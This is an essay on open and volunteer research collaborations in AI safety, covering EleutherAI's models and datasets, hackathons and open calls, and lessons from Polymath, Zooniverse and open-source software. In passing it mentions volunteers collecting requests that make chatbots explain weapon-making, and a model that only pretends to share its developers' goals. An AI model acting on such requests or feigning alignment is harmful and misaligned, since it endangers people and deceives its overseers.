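# Open and volunteer research collaborations in AI safety

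## What is a volunteer research collaboration, and what forms does it take in AI safety?

A volunteer research collaboration is a research project whose members choose to take part, mostly without pay, and work together online rather than for a single employer. AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, has had such projects since at least 2020. Their members have trained language models, written software that other researchers use to test models, studied what happens inside models when they produce an answer, and collected datasets and exam questions. This work can take a weekend or continue for years in public chat servers.

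Mohammad Aflah Khan was studying computer science in Delhi when he saw a tweet announcing Pythia, a set of free language models from a group called EleutherAI. While looking through Pythia's code online, he found a request for help with measuring the models' social biases and sent in his first contribution to the group. He told EleutherAI in a 2023 interview that researchers whose papers he admired were "just hanging out" in its chat server, so he stayed and helped with other projects. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), the paper that describes the models, lists Khan as one of 13 authors and credits him with helping to implement one bias test and analysing the results. EleutherAI's *Staff* page now lists him as a member of technical staff.

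Khan was new to EleutherAI, but he had already written code for several public software projects and, in his second semester, had joined a university lab that worked on hate speech and bias.

### Basic concepts

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Chatbots are language models with further training. The model's output depends on millions or billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, a computer runs the model on a huge body of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually come next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion word fragments. The smallest has about 70 million parameters and the largest has 12 billion.

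Compute is the processor time this work takes. Biderman and colleagues put their total at 544,280 hours on the A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, or 62 years on a single chip. One training run of the largest model used 256 chips for about twelve days.

Pythia is a set of open-weight models, which means EleutherAI put the trained parameters online and anyone can download the models, run them, alter them and examine their internal workings. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers, and outsiders can only send in text and read the replies. This difference matters a great deal for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. It matters less for some research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, because a researcher can learn something about alignment from a model's replies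 alone.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Khan worked on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark made of pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence. Biderman and colleagues wanted such a measure because they were retraining some models with most of the masculine pronouns in the last 7% or 21% of training changed to feminine ones. The retrained models scored as less biased.

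Most of these groups meet on Discord, a chat service where each group can have its own server, a collection of chat rooms called channels. The code usually sits on GitHub, a website where programmers share and revise software. An issue on GitHub is a public note about a fault or a missing feature, and a pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a maintainer reviews and then accepts or rejects. For instance, the Ecosyste.ms index of public issues lists an open request to add a benchmark called MMLU-Pro to EleutherAI's toolkit for testing models. The request is labelled "help wanted" and "good first issue", and maintainers use the second label to invite newcomers. When the work turns into a paper, its authors normally post a preprint, a version that anyone can read before reviewers for a journal or conference have judged it. Pythia, for example, was online in April 2023 and appeared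 later that year in the proceedings of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### Four questions

Many groups call themselves open or community-run but mean different things by it. They differ in who can join, who is paid for the work, who makes decisions, and how much of the work is public.

Joining can mean reading or contributing, and a group may allow one freely and restrict the other. Pay affects which jobs get done. According to EleutherAI's history of its second year, co-founder Connor Leahy and others ran into the problem that unpaid people will not reliably do boring work. Deciding includes choosing what to study and accepting or rejecting contributions, and a newcomer may have a say in both or neither.

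For publicity, the most important distinction is between sharing results and sharing the process that produced them. Many institutions publish finished papers, code and models. Science in the open also makes the discussion and the unfinished work public. The Pythia team, for example, released a preliminary version of its models, then decided that some training settings were not consistent enough across model sizes. One setting, the rate at which adjustments to the model slow towards the end of training, differed between the two largest models and the rest. The team retrained the whole set, which doubled the compute bill, and replaced the public copies in March 2023. It left the old ones online so that others could still repeat experiments on them. A conventional lab might never have shown outsiders the first version.

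An AI company that releases a model's weights is not a volunteer collaboration by these criteria if only its employees could work on the model. Five forms of collaboration meet the criteria, at least in part.

| Form | Example | Who may join | Who earns money | Who decides | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing collective | EleutherAI | Anyone, though learners mostly watch | A small staff | Whoever starts a project, and staff | Nearly everything |
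| Community around shared tools | Open interpretability | Anyone who can use the tools | Varies from person to person | Each project's authors and maintainers | Code, results, many early ideas |
| Hackathon or short programme | Apart Research | Anyone for a weekend, then by selection | Staff; prizes for some entrants | Organisers and judges | Mainly finished work |
| Open call | Humanity's Last Exam | Anyone with a suitable question | The core team; prizes for some entrants | The core team and its reviewers | Most of the questions |
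| Data project | LAION | Anyone, on the public server | Few people | A small group of organisers | Datasets, less of the preparation |

### The five forms in practice

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe how it worked two years later. Anyone could join the server, and people counted as members if they considered themselves members. Someone with an idea would try a few experiments alone, recruit others once the idea looked promising, and then ask for a share of the group's compute and perhaps a channel. Almost all discussion was written, so people in other time zones could catch up by reading it. Everything was open except a few administrative channels.

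That description is slightly out of date. EleutherAI is now a nonprofit with 15 full- and part-time staff. It is as open as before, but it is now clearer about who its discussions are for, and it asks people who want to learn about AI research to primarily observe.

Open interpretability research is done by a loose group of people, with no central organisation, who use the same open-weight models and software and read one another's posts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) is a typical example. Its authors came from EleutherAI, the mentoring programme MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and the safety organisation Apollo Research. One gave no affiliation, and the three lead authors gave Gmail addresses. The paper addresses the problem that single units inside a language model are hard to interpret because they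 tend to respond to several unrelated things. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns drawn from a long list, in the hope that each pattern has one meaning.

Logan Riggs, one of those three, followed the paper with a long post of research ideas and "half-baked thoughts" on how to pursue them. The team's code was already on GitHub, and Riggs invited researchers to a channel on the EleutherAI server. One commenter offered to get involved through that channel, which required nobody's approval. People join such a community by doing something useful with its tools, and each maintainer controls only a particular piece of software.

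A hackathon is a short, intensive event in which teams build or test something against a deadline. Apart Research, a nonprofit, runs them for AI safety, usually online over a weekend. JaimeRV (2025), in *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent*, counts more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons and 485 research reports. Some teams go on to the Studio, which lasts four to six weeks, and some of those then join a fellowship of four to six months. By the time of the post, 105 people had been fellows. The post is an appeal for donations, so it presents the programme favourably, but it openly describes selection as a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit". Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* likewise tells participants that teams with the most suitable proposals may receive an invitation. Entry is about as open as at EleutherAI, but the organisers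 have much more control over decisions.

In an open call, a core team publicly asks for questions, tasks or data and keeps control of the project. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard academic questions, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected from experts around the world. They offered prize money for the best questions and co-authorship for accepted ones. People who join a project through a Discord server can also become co-authors, but a contributor to Humanity's Last Exam could do so with one accepted question, without ever communicating with the other authors.

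LAION, a nonprofit with roots in Germany, assembles enormous public lists of image links and captions, which developers use to train image models. Its relevance to safety comes largely from what that data contains. Phang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that LAION had a public Discord server but used many private threads, and that much of its research took place on a second, private server before the group was ready to show it. They also contrasted EleutherAI with BigScience, a large collaboration on language models that used an invitation-only Slack workspace. All three groups gave their results away, but only EleutherAI let outsiders watch most of the work. This account comes from EleutherAI members, and the arrangements may have changed since.

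The forms also overlap. In August 2025 EleutherAI held its own short programme, the Summer of Open AI Research, after a conversation in its off-topic channel about the many newcomers who wanted to help but had no obvious way to start. Volunteers organised it without a budget.

### Volunteering as a matter of degree

Almost all of these projects include some paid contributors. Five of Pythia's 13 authors listed only EleutherAI as their affiliation. The others listed universities in Britain, the Netherlands, India and the United States, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, or the companies Stability AI and Datasaur.ai, in some cases alongside EleutherAI. An affiliation does not show who paid for an author's time, because an employee may do research at night without the employer's help, or may have a manager who counts it as part of the job.

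In EleutherAI's early years, its members mostly had day jobs and contributed in their spare time. By late 2022, Stella Biderman, who was reorganising the group, was helping core contributors find money to work for the group as a part-time job. At about the same time, CarperAI, which grew out of EleutherAI, had 13 full-time people and more than 40 volunteers.

The size of a collaboration's unpaid part depends on how one counts volunteers. EleutherAI describes "a dozen or so regular volunteers" and outside collaborators alongside its 15 staff, which makes the two groups roughly equal. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports over 200 monthly active members and over 150 community researchers, which makes the staff a small minority. Both can be true, since most people take part only occasionally. A claim that "volunteers built" something could rest on either number, so it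 helps to ask who did the work and who was paying them at the time.

### Why people join, and what they lack

Some people join volunteer collaborations for fun. EleutherAI's account of its first year is mostly jokes and stresses how much the writers enjoyed themselves. Others had a political, or nearly political, reason. According to Phang and colleagues, EleutherAI's early members wanted a model like GPT-3 to be available for public study so that its dangers would not stay hidden inside a company. Most of these members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. In EleutherAI's interview *Naomi Saphra*, a researcher on memorisation in language models gives a scientific motive, which is to understand the training process.

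Volunteers may also hope to advance their careers. Cohere Labs, an AI company's research arm, published *From Showing Up to Leading*, a member's account of three years in its online community. The member joined the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer collective that traces where training data comes from, and was later first author of a workshop paper. A physicist who took part in EleutherAI's summer programme and then became a MATS fellow thought the programme had made them look like an aspiring AI researcher rather than someone jumping on a bandwagon. The organisers chose which testimonials to publish, so these accounts are better evidence of what people hope for than of what usually happens.

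Outsiders run short of compute before other resources. Even with donated chips, EleutherAI trained each model in its Pythia suite only once on each version of its data, because repeating the runs with 25 random starting points would have cost about $10 million. Apart's partners give each hackathon team $400 of compute, which is enough for experiments on existing models but not for training a suite like Pythia.

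Mentors are scarce as well. Any number of people can read along on a Discord server, but someone experienced has to answer their questions. EleutherAI expected about 100 applications for its 2025 summer programme and received more than 500, according to its retrospective. It accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week, 99 participants were still active at the end, and at least four workshop papers followed.

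Lack of access to the strongest models is harder to solve through goodwill. Biderman and colleagues gave GPT-3 only half a mark for public availability because OpenAI charged for its use and restricted the research people could do with it. Interpretability researchers outside the company could not examine its parameters. Riggs and his co-authors instead worked on two Pythia models, the larger of which has 410 million parameters, about one four-hundredth as many as the largest GPT-3.

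## What do earlier mass collaborations in mathematics, science and software show?

Volunteers who lack compute, mentors and access to the strongest models need to choose work that a loose group of strangers can do well. Mathematicians, astronomers and programmers ran groups like this long before AI safety researchers did, and their projects give some evidence about what kinds of work suit such groups.

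### Polymath: mathematics in blog comments

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could work together in public to solve a mathematical problem that does not split into thousands of separate tasks. Crowds could already handle problems that do, such as the search for large primes on idle home computers. The physicist Michael Nielsen quotes Gowers's reasons for thinking it might work in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* Solving a problem sometimes takes luck, and a larger group is more likely to get lucky. People also know different things, so one mathematician may spend weeks on a conjecture that somebody else already knows to be false.

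Gowers proposed twelve rules. Comments should be short and easy to follow, and half-formed ideas were welcome. Nobody should spend two weeks working something out alone unless the others agreed. Technical work should take the form of a module, a short statement that people could use without understanding its proof. Any paper would appear under a collective pseudonym.

The first project, Polymath1, looked for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. If you mark a fixed share of the cells, say 1%, on a board with enough dimensions, the marked cells will always include a complete line. The existing proof was difficult and relied on a distant branch of mathematics. Gowers hoped for an elementary proof of one special case. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009), the first replies came from a mathematician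 in British Columbia, a high school teacher in Arizona and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles. Six weeks later the group had outlined a proof of the whole theorem, using a different approach from the one Gowers had suggested.

Counts of participants range from 23 to 39. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, found 23 people with notable contributions on the project's timeline. A later article by Gowers and Nielsen, which Open Access News (2009) quotes, gives 27 people and about 800 substantive comments in 37 days. A press report on the blog Ekonometrika (2011) gives 39 contributors. All of these are large groups for a mathematical proof, but Gowers had expected more people. He said the number "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

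*The polymath project* (2011), by Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur, found that Gowers and Tao wrote the most comments but that people who wrote only a few also influenced the proof. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, compared the Polymath research projects with "mini-polymaths", which used the same format to solve old problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both had dozens of participants, but a smaller group dominated the research discussions than dominated the Olympiad ones, so the difficulty of the work seems to explain at least part of the concentration.

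The best-known later project, Polymath8, was about gaps between primes. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Zhang had not tried to make that number small, and within weeks people were lowering it in blog comments. Tao and others then turned the effort into a Polymath project.

The method needed a list of k whole numbers that, for every prime, misses at least one of the possible remainders on division by that prime. The list 0, 2, 6 qualifies, but 0, 2, 4 does not, because its members leave all three remainders when divided by 3. The distance from the first number to the last is the bound on the gap, so the aim was to make the proof work with a k smaller than Zhang's 3.5 million and then to find the narrowest qualifying list of that length.

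In *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a collection of participants' recollections, Tao describes how the project divided its work. Two groups sharpened estimates of how the primes are distributed. A third combined the estimates, a fourth used the result to reduce k, and a fifth searched for narrower lists. Each advance went straight to the next group, and for several weeks the bound on gaps between primes fell almost daily. After about three months, k was 632 and the bound was 4,680. Tao put the number of active participants at "perhaps a dozen or two".

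Then James Maynard, who had stayed out of the project to avoid competing with it, went back to some older ideas and found a simpler argument that lowered the bound to 600. It did not need the estimates on which Zhang and the Polymath groups had spent most of their effort. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions. Maynard joined a second phase of the project, which lowered the bound to 246 after about eight more months. The group was very good at improving a known method quickly, but the largest single advance after Zhang's came from a person working alone.

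ThatsMaths' *Massive collaboration in maths* (2019) counts 15 formal Polymath projects after the first. In Polymath's retrospective, participants recall that several of these started with as much energy as Polymath1 but stalled because the early ideas ran into obstacles and people stopped paying attention. Notes from the stalled projects stayed public, and a mathematician later used some of them in a separate paper.

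### The Equational Theories Project: proofs from strangers

Large groups also have trouble knowing whether their own results are right. The first Polymath8 paper was 163 pages in draft, and no participant had needed to follow the whole argument during the work. Co-author Wouter Castryck admitted that he did not understand every detail. Another co-author, Emmanuel Kowalski, checked the draft line by line and found one minor mistake, and the journal's referees found a few more. Kowalski thought a paper of this kind could have serious errors if the group lacked a leader as strong as Tao.

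Tao's next large experiment replaced much of this reading with software. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration that Tao launched in September 2024 to study simple laws that may hold for operations that combine two things into one, as addition does. The commutative law, for instance, requires that x combined with y equals y combined with x. For each pair of laws, the collaborators asked whether every operation that obeys one must also obey the other. A counterexample shows that it need not. Averaging two numbers, for example, is commutative but not associative, because averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

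The project covered 4,694 laws, which gave 22,028,942 questions about whether one law implies another. Contributors had answered all of them by April 2025. Most were easy for a computer. One contributor's search tried every operation on up to four elements and found counterexamples to about 96% of the false implications. General-purpose theorem-proving programs proved most of the true ones. Perhaps two dozen false implications each needed a delicate construction of their own, and the hardest took several people several months and more than 4,000 lines of code.

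Contributors had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A traditional mathematical collaboration has fewer than ten members, who mostly know one another and read one another's work. This project had more than fifty, and at least five of the paper's 34 authors listed no affiliation. Contributors claimed tasks by commenting on GitHub and submitted their work as pull requests. Scripts then ran Lean on each proof, so it did not matter much who had written it. Bolan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the informal proofs contained real errors, which Lean caught. Language models helped little with the difficult cases, though AI systems can now prove much harder theorems.

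Lean can check that a proof supports the statement as written, but a person has to decide whether the statement means what its author intended. Lean also could not have stopped a faulty script from generating thousands of false conjectures for volunteers to pursue. Maintainers therefore reviewed the definitions and the code, assigned tasks and helped people who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues compare the job to that of the senior scientists in a large experiment, and they regret starting with too few maintainers. For example, the project built its own theory of one kind of algebraic object before anyone realised that Lean's standard library already had one.

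### Galaxy Zoo, Foldit and majority votes

Most scientific observations cannot go through a proof checker, so volunteer projects check contributions in other ways. Galaxy Zoo, which began in 2007, shows volunteers photographs of galaxies, asks simple questions about their shapes, and combines several people's answers for each picture. In Foldit, a computer game from 2008, players bend and twist a model of a protein on screen. The program scores each shape by an estimate of its physical energy, since real proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes. Players can see whether a change improves the score without any training in biochemistry.

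*Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) mentions discoveries from both Galaxy Zoo (new classes of galaxies) and Foldit (the structure of proteins relevant to HIV transmission). It also notes that volunteers in such projects sometimes discover things by accident while working on their assigned task. Voting on preset questions could not produce that kind of discovery, because someone first has to notice that a picture does not fit the questions.

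For the set questions, though, voting works well if people make different mistakes. Suppose five annotators answer the same yes-or-no question about a picture, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

- all five are right: 0.8⁵ = 32.77%
- exactly four are right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 40.96%
- exactly three are right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.48%

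If five people each answer correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, perhaps because the instructions were misleading, five answers contain no more information than one, and the majority is right 80% of the time.

Real cases fall in between. For example, all annotators might give the same wrong answer on a tenth of the pictures, while each is independently right eight times out of nine on the rest. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is now right on only 89% of the pictures, and adding annotators cannot raise that above 90%. The votes do not reveal the shared errors, because everybody agrees on those pictures. To find them, somebody has to compare a sample with answers from a better source.

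The biology project BashTheBug pooled judgments in this way. Its volunteers examined photographs of tuberculosis bacteria growing in small wells with different doses of drugs. The title of the resulting paper is a fair statement of its main finding: *A crowd of BashTheBug volunteers reproducibly and accurately measure the minimum inhibitory concentrations of 13 antitubercular drugs*.

### A few people do most of the work

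BashTheBug counted 9,372 volunteers. Almost half of them classified ten images or fewer, while the ten busiest did about 13% of the work.

A small share of volunteers typically does most of the work. Sauermann and Franzoni studied seven projects that started in 2010 on Zooniverse, the website that grew out of Galaxy Zoo. Over their first 180 days, the projects drew a total of 100,386 people, who gave 129,540 hours. At $12 an hour, the pay of an American undergraduate research assistant, that labour would have cost about $1.55 million. On average, the most active 10% of volunteers did 79% of the classifications, and in every project they did at least 71%. About 73% of people never came back after their first day, and together they contributed 15% of the work.

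Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has nearly everything. Sauermann and Franzoni found an average coefficient of 0.85 across the seven projects. They cite figures of 0.75 to 0.79 for open-source software and at least 0.92 for Wikipedia.

The busiest volunteers were slightly faster than others in six of the seven projects, but usually not on their first day. They seem to have gotten faster with practice. A project therefore cannot easily pick out its best people in advance. It has to let many people try the work and give the few who like it a reason to stay. Publicity brings people in, but only temporarily. Activity rose when *Time* magazine wrote about one of the projects, for example, but such surges fade.

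EleutherAI has the same pattern, with many occasional members and few regular volunteers. Phang and colleagues complain of members who start with enthusiasm, then drift away or deliver their part very late. This does little harm on Zooniverse, because somebody else can classify the next galaxy. It does much more harm to a research project if the person who leaves was halfway through code that others were waiting for.

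### Linux and the claim that many eyes find all bugs

EleutherAI's founders took their model from open-source software more than from mathematics or astronomy. The standard example is Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds announced in 1991 and that now runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can read the code and propose a change, and maintainers pass the changes they accept up a hierarchy to Torvalds. The community grew slowly. Nielsen found that six months after the announcement, the mailing list for Linux activists had 196 people, most of them only watching. By 2009, several thousand people had contributed. Nielsen adds that the most common contribution across open-source projects changes a single line, although larger contributions account for most of the code.

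The programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known explanation for Linux's quality in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people use and work on a program, somebody will soon run into each fault and somebody will see how to fix it. Phang and colleagues apply the claim to research, arguing that public discussion gives a project built-in quality control because the community can correct ideas and papers as well as code.

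Two security failures show the claim's limits. OpenSSL is a free software library that a large share of websites use for encryption. In 2012 it began to ship with a fault, later named Heartbleed, in a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message, states its length and gets the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The code was public for about two years before security researchers reported the fault in April 2014. Millions of people used OpenSSL every day, but they did not notice the fault because it did not make anything crash. Very few people were reading the code, and the small team that maintained it had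 little money.

The other case was deliberate. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent about two years making helpful contributions to xz, a compression tool that is part of most Linux systems, and became a maintainer. In early 2024 this person released versions with a hidden back door, which could have given its owner control of a large number of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that remote logins on a test machine took half a second longer than they should. Because the code was open, Freund could trace the delay to its source. But the discovery was lucky, and the attacker had used the public review process to gain the trust that made the attack possible.

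Raymond's claim holds up best for faults that users notice, and is much weaker for faults that go unnoticed until somebody looks for them. Research errors are often of the second kind, because a wrong number in a table looks just like a right one.

### Which AI safety work fits

Three conditions recur in the projects that succeeded: people could work on separate parts without waiting for one another, checking a part took much less effort than producing it, and the finished parts were easy to combine. Participants give similar explanations. Andrew Sutherland, who worked on Polymath8's number lists, credits a clear measure of progress and nearly independent sub-problems, along with a famous problem and an able leader. Bolan and colleagues also name a measurable goal and modular work, and add that their problems ranged from very easy to very hard. Most of these explanations come from people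 whose projects worked, so they may leave out the reasons other projects failed.

Dividing work less finely can sometimes be better. In *Storm Crowds*, Barbosu and Gans (2017) studied a format change on Zooniverse that made contributions less divisible. Each volunteer then contributed less in total, but the complete contributions became more valuable because anonymous volunteers finished more of them and did them well.

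Work on shared software for testing models comes close to meeting all three conditions. Khan could help add a bias test to EleutherAI's toolkit without understanding how the Pythia models were trained. A maintainer can run the new test and compare its score with a published one, and other researchers can then use the test with a single command. The main danger is a test that runs smoothly but gives a plausible, wrong score. Such a test may stay in use for years, especially if there is no published score to compare it with.

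Collecting examples of bad behaviour by AI models also suits volunteer collaboration. If a volunteer finds a request that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, anyone can check it by sending the request again, and the examples go on a list. Writing exam questions is just as easy to divide and combine, but checking them can be expensive. Perhaps only a few dozen people in the world can say whether the answer to a very specialised question is right. Less expert reviewers could vote, but they may make the same mistakes, especially if they all consult the same textbook or AI model.

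Interpretability work can also be divided among many people, since a language model has a vast number of internal parts that they can study separately. Checking the results is harder. If someone claims that a pattern of activity represents legal language, others can test the claim on new texts, or suppress the pattern and see how the model's output changes. These tests can refute an explanation, but they cannot prove it in the way Lean proves a theorem. Combining the results is harder still. In the Equational Theories Project, if one law implied a second and the second implied a third, it followed automatically that the first implied the third. Interpretability has no similar rule for combining explanations of a thousand patterns into an explanation of why a model lied.

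Training a large model is poorly suited to mass collaboration. Volunteers can divide up the coding and data preparation, but the training run is one long job on many linked chips, and a poor choice of settings can mean repeating the whole run, as happened with Pythia.

Conceptual work on alignment is the hardest case. One example is asking whether a training method would produce a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. The question does not divide into parts in any obvious way, and experts disagree about what would count as an answer. It resembles the problems for which Gowers designed Polymath, so a public discussion might help, but most of the progress would probably come from a handful of people who already know the field. Volunteers may do better at criticism. When a computer scientist announced a proof of P ≠ NP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation,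 mathematicians used the Polymath format and wiki to examine it. According to Polymath's retrospective, they reached a strong consensus that its errors were probably beyond repair. They had a written argument to check, and a single fatal gap was enough to invalidate it. A developer's published argument that its model is safe would give volunteers something similar to check.

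## What has EleutherAI produced, and with whose resources?

EleutherAI began by trying to train a large language model, a project poorly suited to a loose group of volunteers. In mid-2020, just after OpenAI announced the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Connor Leahy went on the programmer Shawn Presser's Discord server and half-jokingly suggested building something similar. Somebody replied "this but unironically". That July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened their own server. They called it LibreAI, but soon renamed it EleutherAI after *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty.

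EleutherAI had chips because Leahy, who had once tried to reproduce OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2, still had access to the TPU Research Cloud, a Google programme that lends researchers its AI chips, called TPUs, for free. EleutherAI said a year later that nobody had really expected to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had nothing better to do. They never built a full-size GPT-3. Their largest model has 20 billion parameters, and several things they made along the way have outlasted the models.

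### The Pile

OpenAI had not released the text it trained GPT-3 on, so EleutherAI's members collected their own. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting dataset, which contains 825 GiB (about 886 gigabytes) of mostly English text from 22 sources. These include web pages, biomedical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, film subtitles and the emails of the failed energy company Enron. All 12 authors gave EleutherAI as their affiliation. One of them, the web developer Laurence Golding, found the group's server through a Reddit post, then spent a month downloading and cleaning data.

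The Pile repeats its better sources in the training text. English Wikipedia is only 6 GiB but appears three times. Books3, a collection of books, is 101 GiB and counts one and a half times, which makes 151 GiB out of a weighted total of 1,254 GiB, or 12% of the training text.

To test the mixture, Gao and colleagues trained three identical models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 gigabytes of text. One used the Pile, one a filtered set of web pages called CC-100, and one unfiltered web pages. The Pile model was much better at predicting Wikipedia articles. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 50.1% and the CC-100 model 49.7%, which is no real difference. The Pile model also did best on all 22 of the Pile's own sources, but a model usually does well on text that resembles its training data. Google's programme supplied the compute for these tests.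 OpenAI gave the team free credits to measure how well GPT-3 predicted the Pile.

### GPT-Neo, GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI put the Pile paper online on New Year's Day 2021 and announced a new backer the next day. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, would supply enough GPUs (the chips used to train most AI models) for a model the size of GPT-3. The deal involved no money. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", publish the model's weights, and try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run.

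Meanwhile Black, Gao, Phil Wang, Leahy and Stella Biderman created two models called GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and trained them on the group's Google chips. They thought of the models as practice and left them on their hard drives for months before releasing them in March 2021. The attention surprised them. By the group's first anniversary that July, people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times.

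EleutherAI trained GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, on its spare TPUs because a chip shortage had left CoreWeave still looking for enough GPUs. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki were its authors, and EleutherAI released it in June 2021. It did about as well on standard tests as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on CoreWeave's chips and released it in February 2022. The paper *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of what it took. Black was the main developer, Biderman was lead scientist and project manager, and the paper has 15 other authors. Training took 1,830 hours, about 76 days, on 96 A100 chips. Those 175,680 chip-hours would cost about $264,000 at an assumed rent of $1.50 per chip-hour. Testing took the equivalent of another 920 hours on the same machines.

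The team had the resources for only limited experimentation. They estimated a learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) from the values OpenAI had published for two other model sizes, rather than trying several at full scale. A mistake in the code gave each layer two separate normalisation steps instead of the intended one, and the team noticed too late to restart training. Small experiments suggested that the mistake did no harm.

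GPT-NeoX-20B mostly scored between two versions of GPT-3, which Black and colleagues assumed to have 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the smaller GPT-3 got 33%, GPT-NeoX-20B got 38% and the larger GPT-3 got 44%. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the three scored 20%, 26% and 41%.

| EleutherAI model | Release | Parameters of the largest version | Who gave the compute | A leading model of the time | Ratio of sizes |
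|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Google | GPT-3, 175 billion | 65 |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | Google | GPT-3, 175 billion | 29 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | CoreWeave | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion | 27 |
| Pythia | April 2023 | 12 billion | Stability AI | PaLM, 540 billion | 45 |

The last row uses an older Google model because OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4, which came out a few weeks before the Pythia paper. This probably makes Pythia look larger by comparison than it would next to GPT-4.

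Parameter counts overstate the distance between GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-3. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each word fragment of text:

- GPT-NeoX-20B: 6 × 20 billion parameters × 472 billion fragments ≈ 5.7 × 10²² operations
- GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion fragments ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

GPT-3 was almost nine times as large as Black and colleagues' model but needed only about five and a half times as much compute. By early 2022, however, GPT-3 was no longer at the frontier. Black and colleagues ranked their model 13th in size among dense models, which use all their parameters for every word.

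According to Phang and colleagues, EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B were each the largest English model of their type available for public download when released, excluding an 11-billion-parameter model that performed very badly. Black and colleagues hoped that public access to such models would help research on safety and interpretability, and thought this benefit outweighed the risk of speeding up work on capabilities.

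### VQGAN-CLIP

Some of EleutherAI's work needed very little compute. VQGAN-CLIP, by Katherine Crowson and six co-authors, turns a written description into a picture by combining two existing networks. VQGAN converts a list of numbers into an image, and CLIP, from OpenAI, scores how well an image matches a caption. The program starts with an arbitrary list, generates the image, gets CLIP's score, and adjusts the numbers slightly to raise that score. It repeats this several hundred times. Neither network needs further training, so one GPU is enough.

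A bot on EleutherAI's server ran on the group's unused GPUs and used CLIP to make pictures for anyone who asked. One request shown in EleutherAI's history took 500 rounds and less than nine minutes, and the bot had made over 35,000 images by July 2021. Crowson's team also shared the code as a public notebook, and other people made many variants of it. A member of the server found that adding "unreal engine", the name of video-game graphics software, to a description made the pictures much better. CLIP's training data contained many attractive images captioned with that phrase.

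This work suited volunteers well because each person could try an idea alone for almost nothing, and anyone could see whether the picture had improved. The paper took about a year to write.

### How the Evaluation Harness scores a model

Khan added a bias test to a toolkit called the Language Model Evaluation Harness. Its 2021 version has 17 authors, including Gao and Andy Zou. The Harness needs almost no donated compute because researchers run it on their own machines.

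EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness exists because marking a language model's answers is harder than it looks. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) points out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Evaluations usually avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions.

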